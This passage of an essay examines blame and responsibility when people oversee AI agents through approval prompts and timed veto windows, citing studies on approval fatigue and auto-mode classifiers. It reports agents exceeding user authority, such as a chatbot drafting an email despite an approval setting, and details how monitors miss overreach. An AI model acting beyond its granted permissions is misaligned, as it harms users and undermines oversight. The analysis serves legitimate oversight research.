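| 5 | A repeat of study 4 with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

All five differences are statistically significant, but the one in Study 5 is tiny. Studies 4 and 5 used the same kind of article, so the smaller gap is probably due to who took part. Study 5 also gives the best estimate for the American public, who seem to blame the person only slightly more than the machine.

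Awad and colleagues argue that a machine gets less blame when a person is present. In the first study, participants gave a machine that was the main driver a blame score of 57 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine. But participants may have thought that the company behind a car with two machine drivers had made both mistakes, which would be a good reason to blame it more. Beliefs about ability don't seem to explain the result, because a preprint of the research, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), reports that participants rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent.

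Participants blamed the driver who failed to correct a mistake almost as much as the driver who made it, which is the more relevant finding for an unused veto. Blame for failing to correct the mistake was about two points lower in the first study and seven points lower in the second, and there was no significant difference in the last two.

The same people judged both wrongful swerves and wrongful failures to swerve, so we can roughly compare acts and omissions. The regression estimates in the first study imply a score of about 85 for a human second driver who wrongly swerved and 76 for one who wrongly didn't. In the second study, the scores are about 82 and 68. These gaps are close to the 11 points that the average omission effect would produce on such a scale. However, the driver who swerved was the only one at fault, while the one who didn't shared the fault with the main driver. Swerving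 also overrode a machine that was right, which is like vetoing an urgent warning to a client. None of the stories had a person approve a machine's mistake, so they can't show whether people would blame the consultant more for approving the leak than for missing it.

People can also blame an overseer more for stopping an action than for letting it happen. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a planned drone strike that would prevent a possible terrorist attack but risk a child's life. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. A consultant who expects to be blamed for wrongly delaying an email may hesitate to veto it even when she sees the notice.

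### An override that nobody could use

Awad and colleagues didn't say whether the second driver could realistically have prevented the death. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people with driving licences to read about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car had been driving itself successfully for a long time when it met an unfamiliar situation and asked Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

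Each participant read one of five versions. In one, Robyn was paying full attention. In the others, Robyn was looking for a podcast, reading the news on the car's screen, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control, then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants recognised that distraction made Robyn less aware and less able to avoid the crash, but they still held Robyn mainly responsible. On a 100-point scale, the car's responsibility was about 65 points below Robyn's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below, as estimated with the researchers' model. Participants who thought Robyn less able to take over did not assign Robyn significantly less responsibility. They blamed a distracted Robyn somewhat more than an attentive one, but the blame did not differ significantly by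 whether Robyn had chosen the distraction or just drifted off, or by how long the distraction lasted. The comparison of durations is weak, though, because the version with the long daydream described Robyn as inattentive for only "a few seconds".

Many participants explained that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have supervised it as the manual required. This is a reasonable view of the driver who was reading the news. That driver couldn't react in time, but only because of an earlier decision to look away, like the man who ignored the sign above the treadmill button. The view is harsher on the driver whose mind wandered. Beckers and colleagues point out that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods, but they didn't tell participants this, and 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven such a car. People who knew how hard the task was might have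 been more lenient.

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that observers blamed a person more for a machine's mistake when the machine had a manual mode, even if the person had no time to use it or wasn't able to. *The Illusion of Control*, an account of the research from the American Council on Science and Health, describes a survey in which 454 Americans read about a self-driving car that injured a child. If the car had an override, they thought the person had played a larger causal role and more readily imagined how the person might have prevented the injury. Both were associated with more blame. Yet people prefer to have a manual mode, even when the AI is more efficient and the manual mode costs extra.

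This is the closest evidence on how others would judge the consultant's missed veto. A client who learns that the consultant had ten minutes to stop the email may blame her more than if the agent had sent it without telling her, even though she was in a meeting and couldn't use the window. An undo button that can't retrieve an attachment might have the same effect, but nobody seems to have tested that.

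Supervision may also take blame away from others. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor more responsible when an AI or robot was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, and held everyone else connected with the system less responsible.

### When the person only sets the goal

A car's driver and its software share one task, but an agent's user usually states a goal and leaves the agent to work out the steps. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a case in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' ratings of blame averaged 78 for the AI system and 45 for the user. Their ratings of how much each caused the losses averaged 80 for the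 system and 42 for the user.

A second study varied how much the user had specified.

| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Money, by unspecified means | 50 | 74 |
| Neither: the system chose both the goal and the means | 49 | 73 |

People blamed users much less when the users hadn't asked for the hacking, but blame barely fell further when they hadn't asked for money either. People seem to think that anyone who uses such a system bears some blame, whatever it does.

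When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and the person did the hacking, participants consistently judged the person to be more of a cause than an AI system that had done the same thing. The earlier results therefore don't mean that people would rather blame a machine than a person. When another experiment added the system's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but their view of the AI system didn't change.

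The consultant is like the user in the middle row, because she asked for the figures to go to the client and the agent chose the file. People might therefore blame the agent more than her. But the user in the story had no notice or chance to object, and Arnestad and colleagues' results suggest that a veto window would increase the consultant's share of the blame. The agent's mistake is also more innocent than robbery. About a quarter of participants' explanations for their ratings mentioned what someone had intended or could have foreseen, and 18% mentioned a broken norm. An agent that attaches the wrong spreadsheet doesn't seem to intend anything bad, so people may be quicker to ask why nobody checked it.

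### Asking the overseer

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) measured how responsible overseers themselves felt. Each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying itself. About 30 seconds into each video, a sound announced a critical situation, such as a low battery or strong wind. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

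One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one. In each of the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and every group could select it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

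People with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The one-option group also felt that they had less of a causal role in the crash and knew less about it, which fits the usual philosophical view that responsibility requires control and knowledge. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI system's responsibility didn't differ either, but the results section reports a significant effect, with a difference between the groups with one and six options. It is therefore unclear whether people who felt less responsible assigned some of the responsibility to the machine.

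Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. That doesn't quite fit the tenth video, in which no choice could have saved the drone. The groups with several options only appeared to have a meaningful choice, but they still felt more responsible. They had made mistakes in earlier videos, so they may have assumed that they had picked the wrong action again. People with one option had been offered the right answer nine times in a row, so when the system failed, they had good reason to think that the mistake wasn't theirs. Part of the difference may therefore come from what happened in the first nine videos rather than from the number of options in the tenth.

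A yes-or-no approval request gives the consultant a choice that matters, because she can keep the file where it is by saying no. The experiment's one-option screen also showed one proposed action and a way to refuse it, but refusing did nothing to save the drone. The weaker sense of responsibility people felt with that screen may therefore not carry over to an overseer who clicks "approve". The experiment also varied how many actions people could choose from and did not compare approving an action with staying silent, so it doesn't show that she would feel less responsible for missing a veto than for approving an action.

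Participants rarely rejected every action. The rejections listed in the results section add up to 50 (22 in the group with one option, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six), but the discussion gives 44 out of 2,800 decisions. It may have left out the six from the four-option group. The total of 2,800 also matches the 280 people recruited, not the 274 in the analysis. These discrepancies don't change the main finding. On either count, fewer than 2% of decisions were rejections, which is too few to say much about how people feel after deliberately doing nothing.

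The group that felt least responsible also chose the right action most often, because the right action was the only one they could select. If the AI system had been wrong in the earlier videos, they couldn't have corrected it. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that this one-option group also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options. The difference in autonomy was larger in later rounds. Among people with at least two options, the share of correct decisions was about five percentage points higher for each extra point of perceived autonomy on a seven-point scale. Autonomy may have made them more careful, but repeatedly saving the drone may also have made them feel more in charge.

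### Whether overseers feel less responsible than others think they are

People who fail to override a machine may feel less responsible than others consider them. People often feel less responsible for a task they share with others, and *Check the box!*, a paper on hiring decisions, notes that this also happens when they share it with an automated system. An agent's user could feel only half in charge, while her client sees her as the one person whose job was to check.

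In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people tried grading exams with AI support. One participant felt safer because they could share responsibility for the outcome. But another group felt an obligation to the students and worried about errors. One of its members said that somebody had to be responsible for the grade and "we can't say it is the AI".

How guilty overseers feel may depend on whether they could have noticed the mistake. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) used a scenario in which an AI system misidentifies mushrooms, and found that self-blame was associated with being able to recognise the wrong answer. A consultant who had built the spreadsheet herself might therefore feel guiltier than a temporary assistant would. Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024), in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?*, describe a tendency to overestimate one's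 own contribution to a human-machine team and underestimate the machine's. However, people who overestimate their part in a success might still deny responsibility when the team fails.

Comparing the drone experiment with the stories about Robyn can't show whether overseers feel less responsible than others hold them, because participants in the two studies judged different events on different scales. In some ways, the two kinds of judgement seem to respond similarly. Observers blamed people more if those people had an override they couldn't use, and the drone's overseers felt more responsible when they had several options that couldn't work.

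Felt and ascribed responsibility are most likely to differ when the overseer knows something that other people don't. The consultant knows she was in a meeting for the whole ten minutes, while the client may know only that she had a veto, so she may feel less responsible than the client thinks she is. If she saw the notice and ignored it, she has a reason to feel guilty that nobody else knows about, and she may feel more responsible than others think she is. Because these differences run in opposite directions, their average could be close to zero even if individual cases differed a lot.

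An experiment with AI agents would need to collect judgements of the same event from both the person involved and an observer. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) had one person work with an automated aid while another observed, and compared how the two assessed human responsibility. To test vetoes, researchers could adapt this arrangement by having the first person miss a notice and varying how much the observer knows about why.

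### The moral crumple zone

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) makes the best-known argument that overseers take too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

She argues that automation changes a person's job from doing the routine work to stepping in when the machine can't handle a situation. By then, they may be out of practice, unsure what the machine is doing and short of time. But they are still the person closest to the accident and nominally in charge, so it is easy to blame them for something they had little power to prevent.

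One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at night with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft. The pilots were partly to blame, but blaming them alone leaves out how the automation had affected their readiness to take over.

Elish makes a factual claim, that blame tends to fall on nearby humans, and a moral one, that they often don't deserve it. The experiments on Robyn and on manual modes support the factual claim, but other results don't. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions with 628 people in total, and found that blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on whether that was a person or a machine. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin,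 Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed machine drivers more than human ones. Participants also blamed drivers more for mistakes in simple situations than in new or complex ones, so people may blame an overseer less for missing a problem that was hard to spot.

Little of this research concerns professionals who could have overridden an AI system's output. According to Carro and Lagnado, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed humans and AI systems about equally for harm in healthcare. This finding doesn't show how people would judge a doctor who noticed a wrong recommendation and let it stand, or one who never checked it.

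Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, discuss the concern that AI systems could shield people from blame they deserve, the opposite of what Elish describes. This may be more likely if an agent seems to have a mind. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI system more when they see a mind in it, and Carro and Lagnado note that people then hold the human less accountable. An agent that chats with its user in the first person might therefore draw more blame than a silent autopilot would.

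Blaming the overseer also doesn't necessarily protect the company. In Lima and colleagues' studies, people heavily blamed both the users and the developers of harmful AI systems. But there seems to be some trade-off, because Meier and colleagues found that blaming one party more led people to blame the other less. A company could therefore benefit, intentionally or not, from adding an override that rarely works.

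The moral claim is harder to settle with experiments. Many of Beckers and colleagues' participants would say that Robyn accepted the job of supervising, and a consultant who turned on the veto window herself accepted a similar job. She might also have been able to pause the agent before her meeting. But accepting a job doesn't make someone able to do it, and the developer might still deserve some of the blame for offering a veto window that could run out before she saw it.

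Elish's argument is about how other people assign blame, not how guilty the overseer feels. A consultant who sees the veto as a formality may feel little responsibility and still lose her job over the leak. Punishing her would give her colleagues a reason to check their phones more often, but it wouldn't help when they were in a meeting and couldn't check. The firm could prevent more leaks by having the agent wait until they left the meeting.

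## Explicit approval: what a click on "allow" shows

Under explicit approval, the agent waits until the consultant comes out of her meeting. This protects her clients only if she looks at what she is approving. Most evidence on whether people look comes from programmers, whose agents write code, run commands on their computers and may ask for permission dozens of times a day.

### From one request to standing permission

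Developers first decide which actions need permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked before running a command, editing a file or reading a file outside the starting folder, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can edit files and run commands freely. By default, it asks only when an action would reach outside the sandbox, for example by connecting to the internet, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

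The agent then stops and displays its request. Some requests show every line that would change in a file, and some explain why an action is risky. Most show only the command, on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This can tell the user very little about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a routine-looking request to run a setup script. The user sees the script's name but authorises whatever is inside it. The consultant has the same problem with "Send project figures to client?".

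A user's approval can cover one action, a class of actions or a whole plan. If she clicks "don't ask again", the software saves a rule and runs later actions that match it without asking her. Before she set the rule, those actions would not have run unless she approved them. She doesn't get a veto window either, because the software doesn't tell her when it is about to act, for example by sending another email.

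Many programmers have given this kind of standing permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. It also reports that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, including one that always let Codex start another copy of itself with its checks off.

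Permission can also be hard to take back. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. After they let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, they found no way within the app to withdraw that permission for the session. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval" for a set of actions, but it still created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their instruction. A user who relied on that setting would have wrongly thought she was approving every action.

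### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the approval rate for requests as 93%. The company thinks many users are clicking "allow" reflexively.

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users are catching dangerous requests. If nearly all requests are safe, a careful user should approve nearly all of them. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous, and two users each turn down 3% of the safe ones. The user who also stops every dangerous request approves 96.9% of the total, while the user who stops none of them approves 97.0%.

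The rejected plans are a better sign that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. But a user can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and she might still overlook a dangerous step in a plan she likes.

Academic surveys suggest people often approve without looking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

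Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully checked the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who didn't, a difference that remained after controlling for how much they used agents.

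These are people's own accounts of their habits, and the habits may be less risky than they sound. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete things or to gain extra privileges. If they do, they should catch most dangerous requests, even if they approve many harmless ones with little scrutiny.

### The planted command

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

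The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the commands. In this setting, an AI model called a classifier makes most of the user's decisions to allow or block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), but the testers would have added almost nothing to the protection from auto mode's classifier.

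Their catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could learning, because a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands in a practice environment has learned that requests there are usually harmless. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the people who saw it late may also have differed from those who saw it early. For example, fast clickers may have got through more requests.

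With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. How well the figure applies to people at work is much less certain. The testers were probably less careful because they weren't protecting their own projects, but knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful.

Anthropic also had a stake in the result. It commissioned the study and published it in the article that announced and defended the switch to auto mode. It reported only one kind of error from the trial. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison needs the number of safe commands each side blocked. Anthropic's earlier article reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees.

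A clearly dangerous command should also be easy to catch for a classifier with more than twenty rules about dangerous actions. Auto mode missed 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent, perhaps because of a vague instruction or an earlier approval of something similar.

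People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those actions and still allowed 94% of the actions that the tasks required.

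Yan's requests described each action in plain language, with the recipient, data or amount of money involved. There were only 18, and more than a third should have been refused, probably a far higher share than in ordinary use. The overreach was mild. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the call. We therefore can't tell from the two studies how much each difference mattered, but they show that 13.6% is not a general catch rate for human approval.

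### Real sessions and harder tests

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to share it. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%.

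These were real projects with real consequences, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the trial. However, users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. People who turned on auto mode may have had safer tasks or better habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, auto mode would look safer than it was. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that a standing rule let through without anyone clicking "allow".

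Independent tests of auto mode are scarce, and the most critical one is of an earlier version. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling old jobs. The instructions often left it unclear which files or jobs the user meant. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority, or 81%. Some of these were edits to files in the project folder, which it allowed without a check. The classifier examined 91 of the 142 actions and let through 64 of them, or 70%. It also blocked about a third of the safe actions it examined.

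Ji and colleagues warn that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose borderline cases. They used an AI model to judge the actions, though a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44. They also didn't put the same requests to human reviewers, who might have done just as badly. Still, the consultant's leak looks more like one of these borderline cases than a clearly dangerous command. Her instruction to send the figures was clear, but it didn't specify which parts of the spreadsheet the client should receive.

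In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people stop reading constant approval requests and that auto mode is the better option. He also points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile attacks. His own approach is to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

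### When software reviews the requests

In auto mode, Claude Code still reads files and edits those in its project folder without a check. The classifier reviews nearly everything else. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Codex's Auto-review also uses a separate AI model to answer approval requests instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect at OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer requests for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review approved a larger share of requests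 than Claude Code's users do, which is another reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof of carelessness.

The user now practices a form of management by exception. She sees only the few requests that a model has flagged as suspicious, so she has a better reason to read them. But she may have been away from the task for hours and need time to work out what the agent was doing. The agent takes all other actions without a person's approval, and without first announcing them and waiting for an objection. At most, the user chose the setting that allows this.

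Many users no longer have to choose auto mode, because Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it became the starting mode on every plan with version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Enterprise customers will get notice before their default changes.

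This extends automated review to people who don't write code, but Anthropic's published data cover only Claude Code, so they don't measure how often auto mode would stop an email with the wrong attachment. In the design Anthropic first described, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the contents of files the agent had read. With that design, the consultant's email might have looked like exactly what she had asked for. Anthropic has since added rules about confidential information, so the current version might do better.

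Both companies warn against relying completely on these reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review does not guarantee security, and Anthropic recommended careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### A record or a feeling

If the software keeps a log, even a reflexive click is recorded as an approval. The consultant's manager can see that she pressed "allow" at 3:02, but not whether she opened the attachment. Testers in Anthropic's trial approved a dangerous command 910 times, and in a log each of those clicks would look like a careful approval.

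In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He concluded that people mostly can't provide this oversight, and that the policies let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto junior staff. A company could use a log of approvals to do the same to its employees.

It is harder to say whether someone who clicked by reflex would feel responsible, because nobody seems to have asked. Yan asked participants how much control they had. Their ratings were high under all three designs and didn't differ reliably, although the designs let through quite different amounts of overreach. People can evidently feel in control without being well protected, but they might have answered a question about responsibility differently.

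The earlier research gives reasons to expect both more and less responsibility. People in the pinball experiment felt more like the cause of an event when they pressed a key than when they let it happen, which suggests that even a quick "allow" might make the consultant feel more responsible than a missed veto would. But the participants had thought about which key to press. If she has to click "allow" forty times to get her work done, the click may feel more like closing a pop-up than making a decision. She may not feel that she had much choice, like the drone operators who had only one option.

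Her feelings could also change once she learned of the leak. When she clicks, she may hardly think about the email, so she feels too little responsibility to open the attachment. Afterwards, she might feel very guilty, knowing that she had said yes and that the second sheet was one tap away. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by planting a harmful request and asking people how responsible they felt before and after they learned what they had approved.

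Some evidence suggests that responsibility makes people want more oversight. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 448 Microsoft developers and, according to Wu and colleagues, found that the developers accepted less autonomy from AI in tasks where they were responsible for the outcome. But in Wu and colleagues' own survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action, even though they had more reason to be careful.

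### Getting people to look

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. In the simulation, asking more often helps up to a point and then makes things worse, but the paper does not test this with real reviewers. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's trial is consistent with this result. But the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer requests would probably not have been enough.

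Yan's experiment had a similar result. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions, so participants had 10 requests to answer instead of 18. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the people who had to answer every request. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so reducing the number could still help over a full working day.

Another way to reduce requests is to let people set rules in advance. Yan's third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. Most of what got through did so because participants said yes when the agent asked. They sometimes approved actions they had earlier said the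 agent should never take. Yan couldn't establish why they were so much more willing to approve. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the worst cases.

Developers could also ask users to approve a whole plan. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, and there are fewer plans to read than individual actions. However, nobody seems to have measured how often people spot a harmful step in a plan. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points during a task to confirming it only at the end, but this preference doesn't show how often they would catch a harmful step. A plan also has to leave out details that the agent doesn't know yet. "Find the project figures and email them to the client" would have seemed fine to the consultant, because the mistake was in the file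 that the agent picked later.

To catch that mistake, she needs a request that shows the file's contents. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve several types of risky action, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. Careful people may both inspect changes and refuse risky actions, so this doesn't prove that showing more detail makes anyone careful.

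A developer could also require a reason for each approval. Didion and colleagues recommended this sort of friction, and it has some support from other settings. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues, whose work Yan cites, found that making people stop and think can reduce their overreliance on AI advice. Nobody seems to have tested requiring people to give reasons when they approve agents' requests. If the consultant had to write forty reasons a day, she would probably start pasting the same sentence. A required reason seems more promising for the few actions that could do serious harm, especially if she can't undo them.

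Finally, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that employers could plant harmless fake errors among the real requests to see who catches them, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Anthropic's trial shows that planted errors can measure the catch rate, but not that they improve it. People might read more carefully if they knew that any request could be a test, or they might learn to recognise the fakes.

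## Timed veto windows: how they work and when they fail

A veto window avoids reflexive clicks on "allow" because the agent can proceed without an answer. But how much it protects depends on how likely the overseer is to look before the window closes.

### From notice to deadline

The time a person has to veto an action depends on when the countdown starts. If a ten-minute countdown starts when the software sends the notice, and the consultant's phone has no signal for the next eight minutes, she has two minutes to respond. If it starts when the notice reaches her phone, she has all ten.

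The stop button has to work right up to the deadline. If a user tries to stop an email just before the deadline and the veto takes two minutes to reach the agent, the email goes out anyway. The agent should therefore check for a veto immediately before sending, and the developer has to decide what happens if that check fails. When the connection to the user's phone is down, the lack of a veto doesn't show that the user approves, so a cautious developer would have the agent hold the email.

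The developer also has to decide whether the button cancels only this email or pauses the agent. If it cancels only the email, the agent may try to finish the job another way, such as sharing the spreadsheet through a link. Pausing the agent gives the consultant time to explain what was wrong.

### The chance of stopping a harmful action

The consultant prevents the leak only if she looks at the notice in time, recognises the harm and acts before the deadline. With *P* for probability:

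catch rate = *P*(looks in time) × *P*(recognises the harm, if she looks) × *P*(acts in time, if she recognises it)

If each probability is 80%, she stops only about half of the harmful actions.

The chance that she looks depends on the length of the window and how often she checks. Suppose she gets no alert and checks her phone at random moments, once every 20 minutes on average. The chance that she checks in any tiny slice of time is the length of the slice divided by 20 minutes. For a window of *T* minutes, multiplying the chances that she doesn't check in each slice gives e^(−*T*/20), where e is about 2.718, so the chance that she looks at least once is 1 − e^(−*T*/20).

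This comes to about 2.5% for a 30-second window and 39% for a ten-minute one. The last two columns of the table also assume that she needs two minutes to open the attachment and press the button. The last column adds the assumption that she recognises the problem half the time.

| Length of window | Looks before it closes | Looks with two minutes to spare | Stops a harmful email |
|---|---|---|---|
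| 30 seconds | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 39% | 33% | 16% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 75% | 38% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 94% | 47% |

For the ten-minute window, the three probabilities are 39%, 50% and 84%. The 84% is less than 100% because she sometimes first looks during the last two minutes, when it is too late to check the attachment.

Lengthening a short window helps a lot, but going from half an hour to an hour adds only nine percentage points to the catch rate. No window could raise the rate above 50% here, because she misses the problem half the time even when she looks. Beyond about an hour, the developer would do better to improve the notice.

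The formula also assumes that she checks at random. If she checked exactly every 20 minutes, she would look during half of all ten-minute windows and every 20-minute one. Random checks would catch only 63% of the 20-minute windows, because they sometimes come close together and leave long gaps. Real absences often make her miss even more windows, because they come in blocks. If she is in a meeting from 2:00 to 3:00, she will almost certainly miss a notice that expires at 2:10, however often she checks on average that day.

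### Alerts, nights and several windows at once

Miller notes that a supervisor who has to step in on time might need help, and an alert is the obvious kind. Suppose an alert has a 60% chance of getting the consultant's attention at once, and she otherwise relies on her random checks. The chance that she looks in time rises from 39% to 76% for the ten-minute window and from 2.5% to 61% for the 30-second one, so a short window depends almost entirely on the alert.

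The 60% is invented, and the calculation assumes that missing an alert is independent of whether she checks her phone. She probably misses the alert and skips the check at the same times, because she mutes her phone in the same meetings where she doesn't look at it. Sending more alerts could also make her pay less attention to each one.

Agents can work at night, which makes the problem worse. A 40-hour working week covers about 24% of the week. Without alerts, her chance of looking during a ten-minute window falls from 39% to about 9% if notices arrive evenly around the clock and she ignores them outside working hours. The developer could pause the countdown outside her working hours. If she worked from nine to six, a ten-minute window that opened at 5:55 on Friday afternoon would then close at 9:05 on Monday morning.

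The countdown could also start only when she opens the notice. If she never opened it, the agent would never send the email, just as if it needed her explicit approval. Opening it would start an ordinary veto window. This would remove much of the ambiguity in her silence, but it would also bring back the delay that the developer probably wanted to avoid.

Several windows can also be open at once. If twelve ten-minute windows open together and each email takes two minutes to check, the consultant can check only five emails before the windows close. The agent then sends the other seven unchecked, whereas under explicit approval it would have held them until the consultant approved them.

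Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied a similar limit for drones (UAVs, or unmanned aerial vehicles). They started from an existing formula for how many robots one person can supervise:

number of robots = *NT*/*IT* + 1

*NT* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *IT* is how long a person needs to help it when it needs attention. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person could supervise 16 agents.

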